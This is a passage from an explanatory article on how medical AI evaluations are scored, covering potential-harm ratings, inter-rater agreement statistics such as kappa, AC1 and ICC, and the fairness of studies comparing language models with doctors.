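All these figures describe potential harm, and no one was actually hurt. A panel rates an answer "severe" based on what could happen if a patient received the advice and nothing else intervened. The patient might ignore it, a pharmacist might catch the wrong dose, or the illness might get better without treatment. If 5% of a model's answers could cause severe harm, half of the users who receive them follow them, and one in ten of those who do is harmed, then 0.25% of answers cause actual harm. Vignette studies measure only the first of these three numbers. Wu and colleagues warn against reading NOHARM's results as rates of real clinical events.

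The usual reply is that researchers can't ethically study rare, severe harms by waiting for them to happen. To learn from outcomes alone that a model misses heart attacks, they would have to let patients follow its advice until enough of them had died or suffered lasting damage. With written cases, researchers can find the same fault before anyone relies on the model.

This is a convincing reason to test models on paper first, and such tests can also show whether a safeguard helps. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, in which brief safety reminders reduced the rate of potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1%. The experiment didn't measure injuries, but withholding the reminders from patients just to find out how many injuries they prevent would make little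 sense. Such reminders might also lead models to leave out necessary treatment, which is worth checking because many of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

The reply is much weaker as a reason to treat potential harm as a substitute for actual harm. It applies to deliberately exposing patients to a model that may be dangerous. When millions of people already use a model, tracking what happens to them adds no risk from the model, and it is the only way to find out how often advice judged to be bad injures someone.

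## How far expert raters agree

A panel's scores are of little use if they depend heavily on which doctors did the grading. To check for this, researchers have at least two doctors grade the same answers independently, then calculate an agreement statistic. Researchers can choose from several such statistics, and two of these can give opposite impressions of the same grades.

### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

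Percent agreement is the share of answers that two raters grade the same. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two doctors who each called a random 95% of answers safe would agree on about 90% of all answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

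With two possible grades, such as "safe" and "unsafe", chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares of "safe" grades plus the product of their shares of "unsafe" grades.

Suppose two doctors grade 100 answers and agree on 90. If each calls 50 answers safe, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.80. Now suppose most of the answers are good, so each doctor calls 95 safe. They again agree on 90, all of which they both call safe.

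| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 90 | 5 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 5 | 0 |

Chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = −0.05. The doctors agree as often as before, but kappa has dropped from 0.80 to slightly below 0, the value expected by chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It occurs when one grade is much more common than the other, which is normal in safety evaluations because most answers are safe.

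The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, that uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two grades, the estimate is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters call safe. In the example, that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905 = 0.89.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for general use. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 48 trials (84%), but kappa was 0.042. AC1 was 0.881, which seems a much fairer summary.

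But AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high even when raters rarely agree on which cases belong in an uncommon category. One of the three evaluators never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. The published counts imply that those two chose it for the same trial only once. In the invented example, AC1 was 0.89 even though the doctors flagged ten answers as unsafe between them and didn't agree on any of the ten. That should alarm anyone who wants to know whether doctors can recognize a dangerous answer. The safest practice is to publish the table of counts along with any statistic.

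The paradox also affects evaluations of language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors mark five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only about 14% of the time, pairs of doctors agreed on 89.1% of answers, and the average kappa was 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed on only 82.9% of answers, but the average kappa was higher, at 0.656.

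Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms, because kappa depends so much on the mix of grades. Many papers nevertheless describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". The researchers who introduced these labels admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The labels also don't carry over to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") but an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

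### Weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, whereas weighted kappa, the measure in the cardiovascular risk study, counts larger ones more heavily:

**weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)**

Weighted kappa most commonly weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Suppose two doctors assign triage levels to 100 cases. Each chooses self-care 30 times, non-emergency care 40 times and emergency care 30 times, and they agree on 70 cases. Ordinary kappa is 0.55 no matter how far apart their grades are on the other 30. If all 30 are one level apart, weighted kappa is 0.75. If 20 are one level apart and ten are two levels apart, it is 0.50.

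For scores on a longer scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

**ICC for one rater = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)**

The variance between raters reflects how much they differ in overall strictness. The remaining variance comes from everything else, such as a usually lenient doctor objecting to one particular answer.

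Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in how strictly raters score. If one doctor gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the doctors rank the answers identically but never give an answer the same score. Their ICC is 1.0 for consistency and 0.77 for absolute agreement. Consistency is enough for ranking models, but a study that counts every answer below 3 as unacceptable needs absolute agreement. Geijer and colleagues stress that readers cannot interpret an ICC unless the paper states which version it used.

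### Why published figures differ so much

Agreement between doctors who grade language models' answers ranges from almost none to almost perfect. In the study by Kocaman and colleagues, three doctors chose between answers from GPT-4o and a small medical model, and the single-rater ICC for factuality was 0.076. The Kenyan comparison of models with clinicians also found low kappas. By contrast, *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-rater ICC of 0.972 for two doctors who graded answers in English and Polish.

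Much of the difference in measured agreement can come from the answers rather than the doctors. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares real differences between answers with differences between raters, so it is low when the answers are about equally good, even if the raters are careful.

Agreement within a single panel can vary widely with the quality being rated. In the diabetes study *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 senior clinicians to rate six care plans for one patient on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Three plans came from general chatbots, two from physicians and one from the researchers' own AI system. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.045 for the diagnosis and 0.771 for the Western medical treatment.

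The clinicians' scores for a typical plan varied only slightly more for diagnosis (standard deviation about 0.9) than for treatment (about 0.75). But the six plans' average scores were closer together for diagnosis, all between 3.70 and 4.33. For treatment, the three chatbots averaged 1.37 to 1.60 and the other three plans 3.93 to 4.07. If the plans had differed as much in diagnosis as in treatment, the same scatter among clinicians would have given an ICC of about 0.7 for diagnosis. Both ICCs are also imprecise because there were only six plans. The 95% confidence interval for treatment runs from 0.556 to 0.953.

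The answers in the English-Polish study varied much more in quality. Six models, from GPT-5 to the 11-billion-parameter Polish model Bielik, each answered 30 cases in both languages, and two doctors scored all 360 answers out of 24. Average scores ranged from about 9 to 19 depending on the model and language, and scores also varied widely from case to case. The doctors gave different scores to 125 answers, but usually by only a point or two, much less than the spread in scores across answers. If the answers had differed by only about a point, the same disagreements between the doctors would have given an ICC of roughly 0.5.

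*An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) describes the same effect in language testing. Seven native speakers of Italian scored 120 texts by native writers and learners on a six-point scale. The ICC was 0.67 for all the texts but 0.14 for those by native writers. The raters agreed closely about the native writers' texts, and the ICC was low only because nearly all of these texts got similar high scores. This is a reason for caution about older figures for language models, because ICCs will tend to fall as models improve and bad answers become rarer, even if doctors grade exactly as they did before.

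Concrete criteria also help raters agree. The English-Polish rubric listed the plausible diagnoses for each case, the facts for and against each one, and the tests needed to confirm it, so the doctors mostly compared an answer with a list. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had correctly judged the need for hospital admission (kappa 0.980). The diabetes clinicians, by contrast, had to decide for themselves how well a diagnosis fitted "established clinical knowledge or guidelines".

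These two studies differ in so many ways that comparing criteria within one study gives better evidence. The ten doctors in the study by Philipp and colleagues saw a reference answer when they marked answers correct or incorrect, and their average kappa was 0.612. When they rated each question as easy, medium or hard without a reference, their agreement was only 0.208 on a related statistic. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health chatbot, experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.45 on correctness but 0.14 on communication quality.

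Kocaman and colleagues found that doctors agreed most about which answer was more concise and least about which was more factual. Deciding which of two mostly correct answers is more factual takes more judgment than seeing which is shorter. The doctors could also choose "neutral" or "none", and these options have no natural numerical order, so an ICC is an awkward way to summarize their choices.

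There is less evidence on training, but training can at least prevent basic misunderstandings. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, a study of advice about bruised lungs, one physician marked items as present or absent instead of scoring them from 1 to 5, and the researchers had to discard all of that physician's ratings. But when Kocaman and colleagues trained their doctors in rubric-based scoring, agreement on factuality was still close to zero. The ten German doctors had written guidelines but no joint practice, and they agreed considerably more.

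Professional experience doesn't reliably substitute for training. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* had 79 raters judge the value of pharmacists' interventions in German hospitals. The 31 with at least ten years of experience in clinical pharmacy services agreed with one another less than the whole group did. Experienced raters may rely more on their own habits, but the study doesn't establish why they agreed less.

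Letting raters skip answers can also make agreement look better. The German doctors could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the agreement figures exclude those abstentions. The typical doctor abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so the reported agreement covers fewer of the answers doctors found difficult.

### Where doctors disagreed in HealthBench

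HealthBench provides the largest set of repeated grades. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who marked whether replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply.

Of all the judgments, 77% were "met". Two doctors who gave that grade at random at the same rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The observed disagreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the average among the ten German doctors.

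Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the grades into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician: some are stricter than others overall | 2.4% |
| Criterion: some are harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Residual: everything else | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Doctors still aren't interchangeable, because two who are equally strict on average can object to different replies.

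The residual includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between doctors. Suppose one reply sends the woman with the aching jaw to the emergency department and another sends her to the dentist. If every doctor marks the first "met" and the second "not met", the doctors agree completely, but the difference between the replies still ends up in the residual because the statistical model has no term for the individual case.

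The kappa gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual consists of such differences. For grades of this kind, kappa is approximately the share of variation that two graders have in common, here about 36%. Subtracting the 16% due to criteria leaves about 20% for real differences between cases. Something like 60% of the variation would then still be disagreement about particular cases.

This disagreement could have two causes. A doctor may hold a stable view that others don't share, for example that "call your doctor if it gets worse" is enough of a warning. Or the doctor may have misread the reply or been tired, and would grade it differently on another day. Each doctor graded a case only once, so the data can't separate these causes. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary variation could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on a study of pathologists who examined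 the same breast biopsies twice, so it is little more than a guess for HealthBench. The data also can't show which doctor was right, and most disagreements have no majority because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders.

One predictor of disagreement did stand out. In a subset of 8,526 cases, physicians had separately labeled each conversation by its type of uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
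|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. If a user writes only "my jaw hurts, can I take ibuprofen?", one doctor may picture someone who grinds her teeth and another a heart patient, and they will want different replies. When medicine has no clear answer, doctors can still agree that a good reply should include that uncertainty.

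The criteria may explain part of the gap, because doctors also disagreed more often on criteria about seeking missing context (30.0%) than on those about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). But the type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Adding missing facts to the cases would probably reduce disagreement, but most of it would remain. It would also make the cases less realistic, since real patients often leave out important facts.

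### The same doctor two weeks later

Researchers can ask the same doctors to grade the same answers again to find out how much of a disagreement is momentary. Kocaman and colleagues did this after two weeks, without showing the doctors their earlier choices. About 17% of the choices changed. The ICC between the first and second rounds was 0.927 for one doctor, 0.653 for another and 0.601 for the third.

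These figures are much higher than the 0.076 for agreement between the doctors on factuality. When the doctors in that same comparison of the small medical model with GPT-4o judged factuality a second time, each largely repeated their first choices, with scores of 0.81 to 0.86 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The doctors therefore seem to have disagreed mainly because they held different, fairly stable opinions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three doctors, all working on a company's evaluation of its own models.

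Studies of other clinical judgments show similar patterns. In the German pharmacy study, 61 of the raters repeated their ratings after 14 days. Their two sets of ratings were fairly consistent (an ICC of 0.74 for clinical value), but agreement between raters was poor. *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability* tested a tool for spotting tears in the neck arteries by having five raters judge 40 cases twice. The most consistent rater made the same referral decision both times in 98% of cases, and the least consistent did so in 75%.

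It helps to have raters score a small sample of answers twice, because a rater who reverses a quarter of their own decisions can't agree very well with anyone else. Clearer instructions or shorter sessions might help raters who contradict themselves. If raters are consistent but disagree with one another, they probably need to discuss what the criteria mean.

### What more raters can fix

Averaging several doctors' scores makes the result more reliable because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The variance between answers stays the same, while the variance due to raters is divided by the number of raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result, where *r* is the ICC for one rater and *k* is the number of raters:

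**ICC for the average of *k* raters = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)**

If the ICC for one rater is 0.43, the average of three raters has an ICC of 1.29 ÷ 1.86 = 0.69, and the average of five has an ICC of 2.15 ÷ 2.72 = 0.79. Each additional rater then adds less, and it would take 12 raters to reach 0.90.

Readers need to know whether a published ICC describes one rater or the average of several. For example, Borgohain and Mariathas quote an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians, taken from *MedHELM* (2025), a large collection of medical tests for language models. That figure describes the average of two clinicians, after adjusting for differences in strictness. The formula gives about 0.27 for one clinician, and the average of five would reach only 0.65.

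Other studies show how much averaging across raters can change the apparent agreement. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, about a rare autoimmune disease, reports both single-rater and average-rater ICCs. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, on oral cancer guidelines, and *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) report average-rater ICCs, so their single-rater values in the table are estimates from the formula. Each range covers the different qualities that the raters scored.

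| Study | Raters | ICC for the average | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | 2 | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder* | 3 | 0.775–0.904 | 0.535–0.759 |
| *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 3 | 0.737–0.968 | about 0.48–0.91 |
| *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | 5 | 0.748–0.940 | about 0.37–0.76 |
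| Zhang and colleagues | 30 | 0.585–0.990 | 0.045–0.771 |

With 30 raters, the reliability of the average score reaches 0.585 even for diagnosis in the diabetes study, although a single clinician's score is almost no help in telling which plan had the better diagnosis. The reliability of the average is the right figure if the study uses the whole panel's average as its result, but it is a misleading guide to how well one doctor could do the job alone.

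Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's average score more precisely by spreading a fixed number of ratings over more answers. With 300 ratings, they could have three doctors rate each of 100 answers, or one doctor rate each of 300. If the single-rater ICC is 0.43 and the work is spread over the same doctors, the first plan gives a margin of error about 36% wider. A reasonable compromise is to have several doctors rate a sample of the answers, which is enough to measure agreement, and one doctor rate each of the others.

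Adding raters can't remove an error they all share, as in the example of the dentists who agreed about the strained jaw joint. If every dentist overrates that reply by 2 points on average, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of three scores will be about 2 points too high, with a standard error of 0.6. With 30 dentists, the standard error falls to 0.2, but the 2-point error remains.

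A shared error can even raise the ICC. If all the raters give higher scores to confident, well-written answers, the formula counts those differences in score as real differences between answers. Agreement can also stay high when a shared rubric is flawed. If the English-Polish rubric had left out a plausible diagnosis, both doctors would probably have marked that diagnosis wrong.

The diabetes study contains a possible example of high reliability without validity. The panel's average for Western medical treatment had an ICC of 0.990, and the chatbot Doubao got the lowest score, 1.37 out of 5. Two clinicians later checked the three chatbots' treatment advice against eight areas of care, such as thyroid problems and drug safety. They found that Doubao had dealt adequately with five areas, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek with none. The panel may still have been right, because one serious mistake could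 outweigh good coverage, and the two reviewers found gaps in Doubao's advice on blood sugar treatment. But the researchers didn't ask the panel's 30 clinicians for their reasons, so nobody can tell whether the panel had spotted a real danger or shared a mistaken impression.

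## Comparing models with doctors: answer length, blinding and working conditions

To show that a model "outperforms doctors", a study needs reliable raters who can't tell whether a model or a doctor wrote each answer. It must also give the model and the doctors the same task, the same information and a comparable chance to do the task well. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the setup of the test.

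Suppose a nurse asks a doctor and a model for advice about the woman with the aching jaw. The doctor writes, "Probably her heart. Send her to the emergency department now." The model gives the same advice in 600 words, with five other possible causes, a list of tests and a paragraph on what to tell the family. Either reply could save her, but if the rating form asks whether the answer leaves anything out, the model will probably score higher. A rater who has seen a few chatbot answers will also know which reply the model wrote.

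### The Kenyan study

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases. Nurses in three counties wrote the cases to reflect the patients they see. The cases covered 12 areas, from child health to palliative care. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. Six family physicians, each with at least ten years of experience, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Two of them scored each answer without being told who had written it.

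The table shows average scores for eight of the qualities. Higher is always better.

| Quality | Doctors | Models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Understands and addresses the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Little harm possible if followed | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
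| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| No unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have let the models cover more diagnoses, treatment steps and warnings, which would fit the wide gap on omissions. But the gap on accuracy is nearly as wide, and a longer answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The scores don't show whether the doctors' advice really was less accurate or whether a halo effect from thorough answers raised the models' accuracy scores too.

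Gemini's answers were nearly three times as long as DeepSeek-R1's, yet all five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 on guidelines. This suggests that words beyond the first few hundred added little to the scores, though going from 100 words to 377 could still have raised them a lot.

The researchers also note that the raters found about as little irrelevant content in the models' answers as in the doctors', which is some evidence that the models' answers weren't padded. But the raters had no patient waiting, unlike a nurse with a sick newborn in front of her. At 200 words a minute, she would need about five minutes to read 1,015 words and half a minute to read 100. None of the 11 qualities directly covered how quickly she could find the urgent instruction.

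The doctors and the models also received different instructions. The researchers asked the doctors to respond as if advising a front-line nurse, with a short summary, up to three possible diagnoses, tests and treatment. They prompted the models to answer as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya", use language suited to a community nurse, and draw on local guidelines where appropriate. The paper mentions no instruction to the doctors about guidelines, although the raters scored answers partly on alignment with them.

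Of the 51 doctors, 27 had less than a year of experience. The doctors wrote their answers by hand at a workshop, typically in 10 to 15 minutes per case. The project collected over 5,000 answers before the researchers drew their sample, so if the doctors shared the work equally, each wrote about 100 answers over 17 to 25 hours. Some may have kept their answers short because they were tired.

The study favored the doctors in one respect. Before sampling, the researchers discarded 231 of the doctors' answers as incomplete or poor, and they later removed another 15 that didn't fit the nurse's question. They describe no similar filter for the models' answers.

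The raters saw typed copies, so they couldn't recognize the doctors' answers by handwriting, but they could by length. Three quarters of the doctors' answers had at most about 133 words, far below the median for even the briefest model. A rater who assumed that any answer under 200 words came from a doctor would probably have been right most of the time. Mwaniki and colleagues concede that some raters may have worked out who wrote what. It isn't clear how this would affect the scores, since a physician who recognizes a chatbot's answer might rate it more harshly or more generously.

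### Keeping the lower of two scores

The two physicians who rated each answer often disagreed. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 across the 11 qualities for the doctors' answers, and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Some of the low values probably occur because the models' scores cluster near the top of the scale. Still, individual ratings are a poor guide to which of two answers from the same model was better. The averages, each over about 500 answers, are more reliable, unless all six physicians prefer long answers.

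When two raters differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer, and if they couldn't agree, a third physician decided the score. When they differed by exactly one point, the researchers kept the lower score and described this choice as conservative. This lowers the answer's score by half a point compared with averaging. If raters differ by one point on 60% of the doctors' answers and 20% of a model's, the doctors' average falls by 0.3 points and the model's by 0.1, which shifts the comparison by 0.2 points in the model's favor.

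The rule can't explain the main result. Even if it had applied to every answer by a doctor and none by a model, it would have widened the gap by only 0.5, and the smallest gap on guidelines was 1.39.

The rule matters more for the study's other measure, the probability that an answer scores at least 4. An answer with ratings of 3 and 4 counts as a 3 and fails, while one with ratings of 4 and 5 counts as a 4 and passes. The rule therefore fails more of the doctors' answers on qualities where their ratings hovered between 3 and 4, such as clarity, but very few of the models' answers. Although it gives a conservative estimate of each answer's quality, it can exaggerate the difference between models and doctors.

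### The researchers' defense

Mwaniki and colleagues say they never meant the doctors' and models' tasks to be equivalent. They say the doctors gave the kind of practical guidance they would give a competent nurse, while the models showed the most they could do without constraints. A doctor may have scored low because they sensibly allowed for scarce drugs, patients' costs or a heavy workload. The researchers conclude that the results don't support replacing doctors, and that testing with real patients should come next.

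This is a reasonable defense of the modest claim that models can write thorough advice on Kenyan cases and get high ratings for it from experienced local physicians. It doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that the models' responses were "more accurate, safer and more structured than clinicians", because the doctors weren't given the same assignment as the models.

The choice of early-career doctors is easier to defend, because they often supervise nurses in Kenyan public clinics and so are a realistic alternative to a model there. A newspaper that shortened the result to "AI beats doctors" would leave out the most important detail, that these doctors were early in their careers.

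### Live doctors and doctors with time

*MedRealMM* shows how much working conditions can matter. Its 5,620 cases come from real consultations at JD Health, a Chinese online hospital where patients send photographs and test reports along with their messages. Each case stops just before the doctor gave a reply that required clinical judgment, and the model writes a reply instead. A language model then scores the model's reply against a rubric specific to that case.

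The researchers already had the reply the doctor sent at the time. JD Health limits the length of doctors' messages and expects an answer within roughly 20 seconds, so these replies show ordinary work under pressure. For 200 of the cases, the researchers also asked physicians to write replies with ample time and unrestricted access to reference materials.

| Who wrote the reply | Score on the 200 cases |
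|---|---|
| Doctors with time and references | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7% |
| Doctors working live | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

The best model had caught up with the live doctors but was still well behind the physicians who had more time and references, so a conclusion about how models compare with doctors depends on which group is used. The physicians with more time may also have been better doctors, so time and references might not account for the whole difference of nearly ten points between the two groups.

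The rubrics could have favored either the live doctors or Claude, because Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them based on the live doctor's reply. Physicians then removed criteria that followed that reply too closely. Neither bias would obviously help the doctors who had time and references, so their lead over these models is probably real, though newer models may have narrowed it.

Across all the cases, the live doctors scored higher than each of the 19 models, mainly because they made fewer of the mistakes that the rubrics penalize. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors did. The doctors' biggest advantage was in taking a patient's history, where they scored about 70% and every model scored below 50%. At that stage a good reply is often a question, and a long answer may be inappropriate.

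The models in the Kenyan study were older and weaker than Claude Opus 4.7, yet they easily beat the doctors they were compared with. The Kenyan study and MedRealMM differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the scoring is probably part of the explanation. MedRealMM's rubrics deduct points for specific faults and include limits on length. In the Kenyan study, the only criterion that directly penalized excess was unnecessary content, and the raters saw little of it in the models' or the doctors' answers.

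HealthBench Professional sets a demanding human standard too, with a baseline from specialists who had unlimited time and access to the web.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's researchers changed the doctors' working conditions between the first version of their MAI-DxO study and the published one. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five members of a medical panel: one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the panel's work for errors.

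*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with access to the full case reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the published case doesn't include, this model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't serve as a hint.

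This design avoids several of the problems in the Kenyan study. Doctors and AI systems used the same interface and started with the same facts. The final answer was a diagnosis of a few words, so length and polish gave little advantage. A language model compared each final answer with the published diagnosis.

The conditions were less equal in other ways. The 21 doctors, all generalists from the US and UK with a median of 12 years of experience, couldn't use search engines, language models or other outside resources. Nori and colleagues explain that a search might have turned up the published case, and that some search engines now show AI-written answers. They set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right, and the best of them got 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5%.

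Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, argued that the study had barred doctors from consulting the textbooks, colleagues and other resources they normally rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had already listed the ban on outside resources as a limitation.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 included doctors who could look things up. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that they used textbooks and the internet. The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

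| Cases and conditions for the doctors | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Complex cases, textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| More typical emergency department cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

The critics were right that the ban on references held the doctors back, but allowing references closed only 14 of the 61 points between the doctors and the system. If any doctors found the published cases online, the 36% they scored with references is too high.

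The remaining objection is that the doctors were generalists working alone. A family doctor who sees a patient with a baffling tumor refers the patient to an oncologist and isn't expected to name the tumor unaided. Hospital teams eventually solved these cases, since the journal had diagnoses to publish. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team, and EconoTimes notes that the published study had no specialist teams. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist on hard written cases, but they can't show how it compares with the care that a patient with one of these illnesses would get at a large hospital.

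The complex cases also leave out healthy people and people with harmless complaints, so a system that diagnoses rare diseases too often could still do well on them. Nori and colleagues say they couldn't measure false positives.

### Making comparisons fairer

Researchers can give models and doctors the same word limit, for example 150 words. A model then has to leave out less important points, as a busy doctor does. But most people who use a chatbot don't set a limit, so the test would no longer measure the answers they get. The limit could also hide a strength, since longer answers in NOHARM covered more of the necessary actions.

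Researchers can also leave the answers unchanged and adjust the scores for length, as HealthBench Professional does. To estimate the right adjustment for human raters, they need some long answers by doctors and some short ones by models. The Kenyan study probably had few of either, so researchers adjusting its scores would have to guess how the raters would have scored a 500-word answer by a doctor.

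Researchers could hide the source better by rewriting all the answers in one style. The doctor's "?MI, refer stat" would become "This may be a heart attack. Send her to hospital immediately", and the model's headings and bullet points would disappear. A language model could do this cheaply, but it might also correct a doctor's mistake or drop a warning, so a clinician would have to compare each rewritten answer with the original. For the Kenyan study's roughly 3,000 answers, this would take about 250 hours at five minutes each. Raters would still need the originals to judge clarity, and a 1,000-word answer would still be easy to recognize unless the rewriting also shortened it.

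Asking raters to guess the source of each answer after they have scored it takes very little extra work, but the guesses need careful interpretation. With five models and one group of doctors, a rater who always guesses "model" is right about 83% of the time, so researchers should report separately how often raters recognized the doctors' answers. Raters may also guess "doctor" because an answer is poor. If the doctors' answers really are worse, these guesses will often be right even though knowing the source never influenced a score.

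A stricter test is to label answers at random, so that some raters are told a doctor wrote a given answer and others are told a model wrote it. Any systematic difference in scores between the two labels then comes from the label itself. This means deceiving the raters, which an ethics committee would have to approve, and it works only if the raters believe the labels.

These steps don't help if the doctors had too little time or the wrong expertise. To address that, a study needs more than one human baseline, and good ones are expensive. The Kenyan doctors' answers cost about $3.35 each in labor, or $1,700 for 507 cases. If specialists spent an hour on each case at an assumed $150 an hour, answers to the same cases would cost about $76,000. MedRealMM kept the work manageable by collecting the slower answers for only 200 cases.

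Using several baselines also makes it easier for a company to pick a flattering comparison for a press release. Researchers can limit this by naming the main comparison before they see any results. The best choice is usually the care that patients would get without the model. In a rural Kenyan clinic, that may well be care from a nurse advised by a first-year doctor, while for a patient with a mysterious illness in a Boston teaching hospital, it is care from a team of specialists who can consult the medical literature.

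## Language models as graders in place of doctors

Paying doctors to grade answers is also expensive. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues report in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that researchers in Rwanda paid doctors $9.17 for each answer they graded, while Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same answers for about 12 cents each. At those prices, grading 20 models' answers to 5,000 questions would cost about $917,000 with doctors and $12,000 with Claude. A language model that grades answers in place of a human rater is called an LLM judge, and several used together are called an LLM jury.

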